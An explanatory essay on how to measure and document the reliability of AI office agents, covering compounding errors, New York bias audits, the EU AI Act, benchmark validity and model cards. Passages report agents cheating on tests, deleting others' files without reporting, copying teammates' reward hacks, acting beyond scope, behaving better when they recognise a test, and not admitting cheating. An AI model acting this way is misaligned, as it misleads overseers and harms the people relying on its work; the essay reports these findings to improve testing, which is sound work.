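A classifier finishes its work in one step, but an agent may need twenty to arrange a single interview, so small error rates add up. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any error ruins the task, the agent completes it with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82.

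Repetition has the same effect. If an agent prepares the staff rota correctly on 90% of mornings, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting eight mornings in a row right is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. A vendor would prefer to advertise the 90%, though both figures describe the same agent.

Even a low error rate produces failures if the agent works long enough. Roughly 600 tests without a failure would establish an error rate of at most 0.5% per action. According to *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, an agent with a 0.5% error rate would average five failures in 1,000 unattended actions, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

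These calculations assume that errors are independent, but often they aren't. The 90% might be an average over ten hospitals, where the agent gets every rota right at nine and every rota wrong at the tenth because its staff list is in an unusual format. A randomly chosen hospital then has a 0.9 chance of getting eight correct rotas, instead of 0.43, but the tenth hospital has no chance.

Agents can also recover from errors. Nannini and colleagues list this as one of the distinguishing features of an agent, which evaluates the results of its actions and may retry, change its approach or escalate the problem. If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors in the twenty-step task, its effective error rate per step falls to 0.5% and its chance of finishing correctly rises from 0.82 to 0.90. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance is 0.98. Multiplying single-step success rates can therefore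 understate an agent's reliability, so it is better to test whole tasks. Recovery helps little when an action is hard to undo, such as sending an invitation to the wrong applicant.

Tests for dangerous abilities give weaker evidence when the agent can keep trying. In these tests, evaluators hope the agent will fail, for example at setting up its own computing infrastructure. They divide the task into milestones, start the agent at each one and record whether it gets any further. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what a record with no successes proves about an agent that can keep trying.

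How many attempts a fixed test set can cover depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose a task has four milestones, the agent fails all ten tests at each, and the developer wants 97.5% confidence that the chance of it completing the whole task is at most 1%. Counting each try at a milestone as one attempt, the tests support that claim for 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if it keeps its progress. Many agents can save files between attempts, which puts them closer to the second case.

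Even these figures assume that the agent's success rates at any point in deployment will be no higher than those measured from the prepared starting points. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that the tests do not check this assumption.

### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit.

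The definition in New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) describes a classifier. The tool must issue "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, that substantially assists or replaces human discretion, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*. The law excludes junk email filters, calculators and spreadsheets. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) adds tags and rankings to the list of simplified outputs and excludes tools that only translate or transcribe text. It also limits the law to employers who rely solely on the output, give it more weight than any other criterion, or let it overrule other conclusions.

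If the ward manager worked in New York and invited the agent's top eight applicants without looking further, the law would probably apply, since a ranking is a simplified output. It is less clear whether it would apply if she asked for a paragraph on each applicant's strengths and then made up her own mind. The agent can do either, so here too whether the law applies would depend on what she asked for.

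The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects people, this is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose the forty applicants are twenty women and twenty men, and the agent shortlists nine women and six men. The selection rates are 0.45 and 0.30, so the impact ratio for men is 0.30/0.45, or 0.67. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.67 and keep using the tool.

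With only forty applicants, the 0.67 means very little, because an agent that picked fifteen names at random would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The department's worked example, for a tool that scores "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for a group of twelve people. The rule doesn't require employers to publish a margin of error with such figures.

The rule is better on the choice of data. Auditors normally have to use historical data from employers' use of the tool, and may use test data only when there is too little history. This keeps the audit closer to real use than a laboratory test would be. Banks do something similar when they compare a credit model's forecasts with later defaults. But auditors may pool data from several employers, and an employer new to the tool can rely entirely on other companies' results.

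In practice, the audits have often fallen short even for ordinary hiring tools. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in 44 reports. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. Some of the test data were useless. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit didn't test the hiring tool.

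Fifty-three percent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Missing data made the results still harder to interpret, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low the ratios could be if all of these applicants belonged to the group in question, and 70% could have fallen below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is unlikely to hold. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

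When 155 student investigators checked 391 employers, they found audit reports from 18 of them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) attributes this partly to the law itself, because employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether it covers them. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law or has decided that its recruiters give the score too little weight for the law to apply.

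The city was not much better at finding violations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in 32 published audits where city officials had found only one. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the responsible department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

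An office agent would add to these difficulties. Auditors need the sex and race of every applicant, but nobody records these when a manager types a request into an assistant, so the agent's vendor would probably have to use test data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also leaves open whether an auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole decision process. A scoring model is one step that an auditor can isolate. An agent might collect the applications, remove some, rank the rest and send the invitations, and an audit of the ranking alone would miss the applicants it had already removed.

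### Accuracy, robustness and consistency in the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. It doesn't define the appropriate level. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interacting with people or other systems.

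Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy and consistency are a poor fit for agents. Accuracy needs a standard of correctness, which many agent tasks lack. Consistency has the same problem because, in practice, evaluators measure it by checking how much accuracy or robustness varies over time. Knowing that an accuracy figure is stable doesn't help if the figure means little.

They are right about tasks such as allocating scarce housing, but a vendor can often say what counts as a failure even when no single answer is correct. Deleting an unread complaint while sorting an inbox is a failure, for example, and so is sending a patient's letter to the wrong address. The 3/*n* rule requires only a definition of failure, so a vendor could list such errors and declare how often the agent makes them. A hospital would learn something useful about safety from this, but little about how well the agent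 sorts the inbox.

Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness suits agents better because it concerns stable behaviour under changing conditions and doesn't need a fixed right answer. Many failures of agents develop over time and through contact with other systems. Their example, which predates today's agents, is of pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that learned to collude, raising margins at drivers' expense. Each station's software could have been working correctly, so testing one program alone might have found nothing.

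However, the Act treats robustness narrowly, mainly as resistance to technical faults, and the remedies it names are backups and fail-safe plans. Backups would not have stopped the petrol stations from colluding, for example. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act focuses on biased outputs that feed back into later decisions. Gardhouse and colleagues object that this approach leaves out agents whose objectives change, or that pursue the right goal in a way nobody intended.

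Article 15 also doesn't require a provider to report what share of actual use its tests covered. The provider has to declare the accuracy level and the metric, and "99.9% of 3,000 office tasks" gives both. The hospital would still not know whether any of those tasks involved ranking job applicants.

### The European standards

The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one can presume that it meets the legal requirement the standard covers. The draft standard on accuracy and robustness is prEN 18229-2.

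Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 the text of this draft was confidential and had not reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish the standards in the last quarter of the year. To save time, they planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a successful enquiry vote. By October, only the quality-management standard had come out, so providers still had no finished European standard for measuring accuracy.

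Some of the supporting standards are still designed around older kinds of AI. ISO/IEC 4213 covers performance measurement for classification, regression, clustering and recommendation. That includes a classifier that ranks CVs and the ranking step of an agent's work, but not whether the agent chose the right files, used its tools properly or stopped when it should have. Other drafts cover evaluation of language processing and computer vision, which are also parts of what an agent does.

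Nannini and colleagues report that CEN and CENELEC, which are writing the standards, have publicly recognised agents as a distinct compliance challenge. They also cite a report in which The Future Society, a policy organisation, expects the standards to fall short on agents' risks. It is hard to know whether that is right until the accuracy standard is public.

A vendor can use a fixed test set to put a limit on an agent's failure rate if the agent's job is narrow enough. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, evaluates systems on a narrow clinical task. It uses one set of cases to choose a threshold that determines which cases the system handles alone and which go to a human reviewer. It then freezes the threshold and tests the system on 375 new cases. For the cases the system keeps, the paper calculates an exact 95% lower bound on the success rate. If a system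 kept all 375 and made no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.8%.

This is close to how a vendor would test a classifier, and it works because the task is fixed in advance. The calculation is weaker for cases that go to a person, because the paper assumes a success rate for the reviewers without a confidence bound. A hospital with rushed reviewers could do worse than the published figure.

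## What measurements of agents show about test scores

A bound such as 3/*n* is useful only if the test measures the ability the customer cares about and the agent behaves at work as it did in the test. The vendor of a CV classifier can mostly assume both. Researchers have examined both assumptions for general-purpose models and agents and found many problems.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

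A test has construct validity if it measures what its users say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where researchers use questionnaires to assess traits they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. Construct validity is hardly an issue for the CV classifier, because its vendor claims that the model agrees with a hiring panel nine times in ten, and the test counts those agreements. The office agent's vendor wants to claim that its product is good at office work, which nobody can measure directly. The vendor has to choose tasks to represent office work, and those tasks may represent it badly.

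Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well researchers make this choice. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for new benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks with a scoring rule), and 29 experts reviewed the 445 papers whose benchmarks tested language models. Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 22% didn't define what they were measuring, and almost half of the definitions in the other papers were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and just over half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

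One example is the AIME, an American mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam's writers therefore choose numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it handles awkward ones. An office benchmark could have the same problem if its designers invented all the emails, because invented emails tend to be clear about what the sender wants.

The review stops at 2024 and leaves out most of the tests that AI companies build for themselves. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately. Still, a vendor reusing a public benchmark as compliance evidence will mostly choose from the benchmarks the review covers and their successors.

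A vendor can check part of this with data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard criteria. Scores on different tests of the same ability should correlate with each other, and they should do so more strongly than they correlate with scores on tests of other abilities. If models that do well on one diary-management test do badly on another, at least one of the tests is measuring something other than diary management.

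### Passing without solving

An agent's score can also mislead when the agent got its answers in a way the testers didn't intend. Suppose the office agent's vendor tests it on old job applications, and the same folder contains the hiring panel's minutes. The agent could copy the panel's ranking from the minutes and agree with the panel every time. A classifier can't do this, because it receives only the CV.

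NIST, the US standards institute, reports that Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught some of them looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. NIST also reports that agents taking SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, searched the project's history and found information about later versions of the code.

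Cheating can greatly inflate an agent's test score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. In the worst case, cheating inflated a model's score fivefold.

Kouremetis then told the models to solve the tasks legitimately. Under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. So a vendor that forbids cheating in its test instructions still has to read the logs.

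### Running the same task five times

A classifier that scores the same CV twice normally gives the same result. An agent given the same instructions twice may succeed at the task the first time and fail the second, and a test that runs each task only once can't detect this.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used two benchmarks to test 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers ran each task five times. They also repeated the tasks with reworded requests, with faults in a fifth of the tool calls, and with changed data formats.

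An agent's consistency score on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it completes the task, and its overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1, and so does one that fails all five, because the customer knows what to expect either way. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

All the models, including the newest, scored low on this measure. The overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well agents judge their own work, improved only a little over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

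This measure is not entirely independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe all their measures that way. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs can't score below 0.64 for consistency, however its failures are spread over the tasks, and that minimum rises as accuracy approaches 100%. The study also predates GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, which may well do better. Its warning applies most to tasks that agents get right about half the time, and hospitals don't know in advance which of their tasks those are.

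The agents handled faulty tools and changed formats well but had more trouble with reworded requests. The researchers had a model rewrite each request the way people type, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may run a completely different search. This is a problem for the office agent's vendor, whose customers type their requests between other tasks.

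A hospital also can't count on the agent to point out its doubtful work. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent after each task how confident it was, on a scale from 0 to 100. Recent models have become better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at telling which of their answers are wrong. On τ-bench, most models' confidence scores were no better than chance at identifying wrong answers, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

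Rabanser and colleagues also compare the actions an agent takes in different runs, which doesn't require a correct answer. They found that agents usually chose similar kinds of action but took them in a different order. This comparison helps with the objection from Gardhouse and colleagues that consistency means little where no correct answer exists. A vendor could report the same comparison for a task like "sort out my inbox".

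The study covers two benchmarks with one software setup for each, so other agents could have quite different profiles. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in them. Agents were much more accurate on the remaining 26, so some of their apparent failures had been mistakes in the test.

### Twenty models and one cheating test

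The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

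A deployer's choice of model therefore matters a great deal. All 20 models faced the same scenarios, and a gap of 62 percentage points is far too big to be chance. The developer's name is a less useful guide, since Google's newer Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%. A hospital whose vendor still uses Gemini 3.8 Flash has good reason to ask for another model, or at least an explanation.

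Small differences in score are much less informative. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so this figure alone isn't enough for a buyer to choose between the leading models.

Averaging failure rates over different tasks can also hide a serious weakness. A rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that the agent cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Gray Swan publishes its results by environment, so a buyer can check for this, but still has to judge which environment is most like a hospital office.

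Cheating is also only one kind of failure, and an agent that never cheats can still rank nurses badly. The order of the models changes when Gray Swan tests something else. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how often agents try to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. It counts as cheating any forbidden or out-of-scope action that an agent takes as a shortcut to its goal. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to cheat. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs).

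Kouremetis found a cheating rate of 33.0% in the same broad kind of test, and cites an earlier NIST figure of 0.3% for logs from a benchmark called Cybench. The models, tasks and detection methods all differed, and NIST warns that its review can miss cases. Even so, a hundredfold difference suggests that anyone quoting a cheating rate for AI agents should name the test.

Whether an agent cheats also depends on what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, built on six models, that could see a record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

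The hospital's office agent may soon exchange messages with agents from a payroll firm and a recruitment agency. If it does, a cheating rate the vendor measured on a single agent could be far too low.

### Tests made of single prompts

Many safety tests send a model one request and grade the reply. But ward managers give an office agent a series of small jobs over an afternoon, and each job builds on the files from the one before.

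Bisconti and colleagues designed *Boiling the Frog* to test agents under these conditions. Its 157 chains of requests begin with harmless edits to office files, and most include a risky request later. The agent fails only if it puts a file into an unsafe state, whatever it writes in its reply. For example, an agent fails if it weakens an approval rule in the file while giving a careful-sounding answer.

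Nine models failed in 44.4% of cases overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, failing in 20.5% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did worst, at 92.9%. Both are small models, and larger or newer ones may do better. The 44.4% figure alone doesn't show how many failures were due to the gradual approach, since some models might have made the same change if asked outright. It does show that agents can cause harm in a way that a test of single replies isn't built to detect.

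The software around the model changed the results too. In one setup, GPT-5.3 failed in only 3.8% of cases, but it also did less of the harmless work. A vendor that reports a low failure rate should also report how much useful work the agent completed, because an agent can pass this kind of test by doing nothing.

China's approval process for general-purpose systems tests them with single prompts. Before offering a chatbot to the public there, a company normally has to assess its safety and then register it with the authorities. TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, sets out the assessment method, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has since adopted its question-bank approach.

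Under TC260-003, the provider compiles at least 2,000 test questions on 31 listed risks, ranging from subversion of the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Two more banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals. In samples of at least 300 questions from each bank, the service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

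This method avoids one weakness of the European approach because it starts from a list of forbidden outputs, so it works even if the provider doesn't know what people will use the service for. It also penalises a chatbot that avoids unacceptable answers by refusing everything. But a service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, and because the provider compiles the question bank, the result depends on how hard the provider tried to find difficult questions. A random sample from that bank measures how the service does on the provider's own questions, which may be very different from what customers ask.

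The method misses most of what matters about an agent. An assessor could put "rank these forty applicants" in the prompt bank and find nothing objectionable in the reply, but wouldn't learn whether the agent had opened all forty applications or had already emailed the top eight.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a pressure vessel, a language model may behave differently in tests than in use, because it can sometimes detect that it is being tested.

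*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell if 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Both models and people found tests easier to spot in agent transcripts than in chats. Those models are now old, and there is little reason to expect current ones to do worse.

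Needham and colleagues asked models directly whether they were being tested. *When agents prefer hacking to failure*, a forum post, describes experiments with an impossible programming task in which Claude Opus 4 brought up testing in its own reasoning. Recognising a test would not affect the results if models behaved the same way regardless. For its 2025 system card on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed internal activity linked to recognising tests, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some cases. This is fairly direct evidence that recognition can improve a test result, though it concerns one model and not ordinary office work.

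More test runs don't help if an agent behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 0.1% of the runs it judges to be tests and in 2% of those it judges to be real work. Another million test runs would only measure the 0.1% rate more precisely.

Training may produce a similar gap even when the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to show whether a model's aims are acceptable, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Asking the model doesn't help much either, because AISI found that models didn't always admit to cheating. AISI also found that reading the models' written reasoning didn't reveal every case.

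### What better tests would fix

Most of these researchers want to improve testing, not give it up. Several of their remedies are already in use.

The simplest safeguard is to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and Bean and colleagues advise holding some questions back. Rabanser and colleagues also propose generating new variants of each task, with renamed fields and reordered data. These measures largely prevent a model from memorising the answers or finding them online. They don't stop an agent from getting the answers from the testing software, and a model can still recognise that it is being tested when the questions are new.

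Secrecy also makes a test's errors harder to find. Other researchers could find the 24 faulty airline tasks because the tasks were public. If a vendor keeps its test secret, a customer can't know whether half the answers are wrong unless someone independent can inspect it.

Realistic environments, with working mailboxes and files that persist from one job to the next, let a tester check what the agent did instead of what it wrote. They may also be harder for the agent to recognise as tests. But they give the agent more ways to cheat and do damage. In one AISI test, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model kept looking for a solution, and wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems. This set off a security alert but caused no harm.

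Repeated runs show whether an agent always fails at the same tasks or occasionally fails at all of them. The hospital can stop giving the agent tasks it always fails, but if any task might fail, somebody has to check everything. Five runs cost about five times as much as one, and they add no new kinds of task, so they don't show how the agent handles work the vendor didn't think of.

A test in the deployer's own setting addresses the largest gap, because it uses the hospital's files, its software and its managers' way of writing. The personnel department could take 100 applications from past recruitment rounds, remove the panel's notes, and have the agent rank them five times under two or three wordings of the request. It could then check whether the top eight stayed the same and compare them with the people the panel invited. The hospital would probably learn more about how the agent ranks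 nurses from an afternoon of this than from any public benchmark.

One such trial is still a small sample, and it covers only the task the hospital thought to test. A manager who asks the agent for something new the next day has no trial result for that task. Many deployers also have nobody who could design even a trial like this, which is a reason for vendors to supply one with the product.

All four remedies improve the test, but finding out whether test scores predict behaviour in use also requires measuring that behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have given early warning of three well-known failures, including a coding agent that deleted a company's database. But they matched the measures to the failures afterwards, which is much easier than predicting failures.

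Reports from users can't fill this gap yet. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts. A language model sorted the complaints into overlapping categories. About 43% concern agents that did more than they should have, 17% destructive actions, and only 6% reward hacking, the kind of cheating that Gray Swan tests for. If these shares are roughly right, a low cheating score covers only a small part of what bothers users. But the complaints don't yield a failure rate, because nobody has verified them or knows how many tasks the agents completed without a complaint.

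With its customers' consent, a vendor could draw 1,000 real tasks a month at random, have people check the results, and publish the failure rate next to the test score. After a year, buyers would know how far to trust the score.

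## Model cards and technical documentation

Vendors need to publish their products' known failure rates where customers will look. For machine-learning models, that is usually the model card, a short document that developers release with the model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented it at a conference in January 2019. Their two worked examples are a classifier that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores online comments for toxicity, but they expected the format to suit any trained model.

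### A card for the nurse classifier

Mitchell and colleagues wanted a one- or two-page model card that buyers, policymakers and the people affected could all use. Companies had released face-recognition systems that made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and people discovered this only after the products were in use. The card therefore breaks down a model's results by group.

The main fields for the classifier that ranks nurses might contain the following. The details are invented, and the results come from the same 1,000 test CVs as before.

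- Intended use: ranks CVs of applicants for hospital nursing posts, for trained recruiters who make the decision.
- Out-of-scope uses: posts other than nursing, scanned or handwritten CVs, and rejecting anyone whose CV no recruiter has read.
- Factors: the applicant's sex, age group and country of training.
- Metrics: the share of CVs on which the classifier agrees with the hiring panel.
- Evaluation data: 1,000 applications to two hospitals, kept out of training.
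- Results: 90% agreement overall, with 92% for the 800 applicants who trained in the country and 82% for the 200 who trained abroad.
- Caveats: the panel's own ratings may be biased, and the test set contains few applicants over sixty.

A recruiter can use this card to decide which CVs to read herself. The classifier's result differs from the panel's for 18% of the nurses who trained abroad and 8% of the others, so she should read the CVs of those who trained abroad whatever their score. The overall figure would have hidden this difference. Mitchell and colleagues found a similar weakness in their smile detector, where a much larger share of the reported smiles was false for older men than for other groups.

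Mitchell and colleagues' toxicity card compares two versions of the same product. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. The researchers conclude that developers should update the card with every release. They acknowledge that a card is only as reliable as the person who writes it, and they also recommend outside audits.

### The same fields for the office agent

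Developers can define the intended use on a model card as broadly as they like, so the office agent's vendor could enter "assists staff with office work". But Mitchell and colleagues advise developers to consider the intended use when they choose which groups to compare, which errors to count and which data to test on. A use as broad as "office work" gives the vendor no basis for any of these choices.

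A model card's list of out-of-scope uses has no obvious stopping point when the model is a general-purpose agent. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" (Mitchell et al.) uses the list for near misses, such as giving colour photographs to a model made for black-and-white ones. An agent accepts any request a user can type, so a full list would range from ranking applicants to setting drug doses, and few people would read it all. The vendor could write "high-stakes decisions" instead, but then a ward manager using the agent would have to decide whether shortlisting applicants counts as one.

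An agent's performance may vary with the language of the request, its wording, the length of the attachments, the number of earlier steps, the tools available and the people concerned. If each of these six factors had only three settings, there would be 3⁶, or 729, combinations, and a test of 3,000 tasks would cover each one about four times on average.

Some of the metrics fields on the agent's card stay empty. A classifier's card should give the decision threshold, the score above which the model answers yes, but the agent has no such score for most of its work. The vendor can still report that the agent completed 94% of its test tasks. The other 6% could include anything from a missing line in the minutes to an email sent to the wrong patient, whereas the classifier's 10% error rate refers to one kind of mistake.

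The card is most likely to mislead in its evaluation data. A vendor without its own tests may copy benchmark results from the company that developed the model. Those results may be accurate, but the developer ran the tests with its own tools and instructions, so they describe a different agent. The vendor can't fill in the training data unless the developer discloses them.

In the caveats, the vendor will probably write that the agent can make mistakes and that users should check important work. This is true of every agent on the market and doesn't help the ward manager, who has no way to know which parts of the work need checking.

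### What a model card leaves out

Suppose two hospitals buy the office agent from the same vendor, and both copies run on the same model. At the first hospital, the agent can read mail and write drafts. At the second, an administrator has also let it send mail and edit personnel records, and it keeps notes from earlier conversations. A ward manager at each hospital types "Deal with the nursing applications."

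A model card could correctly describe a model used at two hospitals without showing how differently the agents built on it act. Suppose a manager at each hospital asks an agent to rank job applicants. At the first hospital, the agent gives the manager a draft ranking. At the second, it finds a note that the manager once complained about staff with long commutes, so it ranks the applicants by distance, emails rejections to the bottom thirty and closes their files.

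The main fault of model cards when developers use them for agents is that they describe a model, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, permissions, memory, instructions and connected systems. This is much less of a problem for a classifier, because the model is nearly the whole product. Nannini and colleagues point out that most agents share the same basic design, in which a language model calls tools. But the legal duties that apply to an agent depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect, none of which is a property of the model.

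A model card is still useful to the vendor when choosing between models, because if a model often misreads tables, most agents built on it probably will too. The hospital needs information about what the vendor and its own administrator added afterwards.

### How well developers fill in model cards

An agent's documentation may be thin simply because developers document most models poorly. The best evidence comes from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found that about 43% of the site's 74,970 models had a card in October 2022, though the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

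Of the 32,111 cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Among cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section, but 89% of those limitations sections contained disclaimers, which protect the developer more than they inform the user. Across all cards, only about 8% of the sections on uses covered improper uses.

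Newer figures look similar but may be less reliable. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an automatic tool on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool found technical limitations for 16.7% of them and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%. It found no statement of intended use for any model, which is hard to believe. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may influence which fields appear.

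An automatic search can easily miss information, because developers don't agree on headings. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in 100 cards, including 97 for information about usage. It rated about 60% of these cards as covering out-of-scope uses and about 65% as covering safety evaluation, though often superficially. But a small sample may favour better-known models, and *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studied 66,909 models on the site, found that popular ones consistently had longer cards. The true rates for all models probably lie between those in *AI Transparency Atlas* and those from the automatic search.

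Liang and colleagues wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took an average of 40 minutes, and downloads of the models rose moderately compared with a control group. The time it takes to write a card therefore hardly justifies an empty limitations section. Identifying the limitations takes much longer, and for an agent that work may never be finished.

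### From model cards to system cards

The largest AI companies now publish system cards with their main releases. These safety reports are much longer than model cards and concentrate on the harm a model could do. Mamirov and colleagues compared the documents for several models released in 2025. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 covers test attacks by several outside groups, biological and cybersecurity risks, deception, and flattery of users. Anthropic's reporting on Claude 4.5 covers risks from agents, cheating on tasks, and research into the model's internal workings. Newer models have since replaced both models.

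The 2019 model card format has no field for whether a model deceives its users or cheats on its tasks, and both matter more once the model can send emails. Reporting these results is a clear improvement for anyone building an agent, because they can compare models on both before choosing one.

The hospital still can't learn from a system card how often its agent will misrank nurses, because the developer tested for other things. It also can't learn whether the developer's safety results hold with the vendor's tools and instructions. If the vendor has moved to a newer model since the purchase, the hospital may be reading the wrong card. Mamirov and colleagues complain that many system cards are too general to act on and that developers often don't update documentation when they change a model.

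The name "system card" is also a little misleading, because the system it describes is usually a model and its developer's own safeguards. The hospital uses a different system, which the vendor built and an administrator configured.

Mamirov and colleagues' scoring scheme also has no entry for tools, permissions or memory, so a developer could earn full marks without mentioning any of them. The scheme gives 45% of the marks for safety evaluations and critical risks, and xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic each scored around 80%.

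### What EU law requires in writing

When a vendor builds an agent on another company's model, the AI Act regulates the model and the agent separately, as Nannini and colleagues explain. The developer is responsible for the model and the vendor for the agent.

Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to keep two sets of documents. The first, described in Annex XI, is for the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, which can request it. It covers the model's intended tasks, design, training, data, energy use and evaluation results, with more detail for the most advanced models. The second, described in Annex XII, is for companies that want to build products on the model. It covers the intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, how the model works with other software, the format and maximum size of inputs, and the type and origin of the training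 data.

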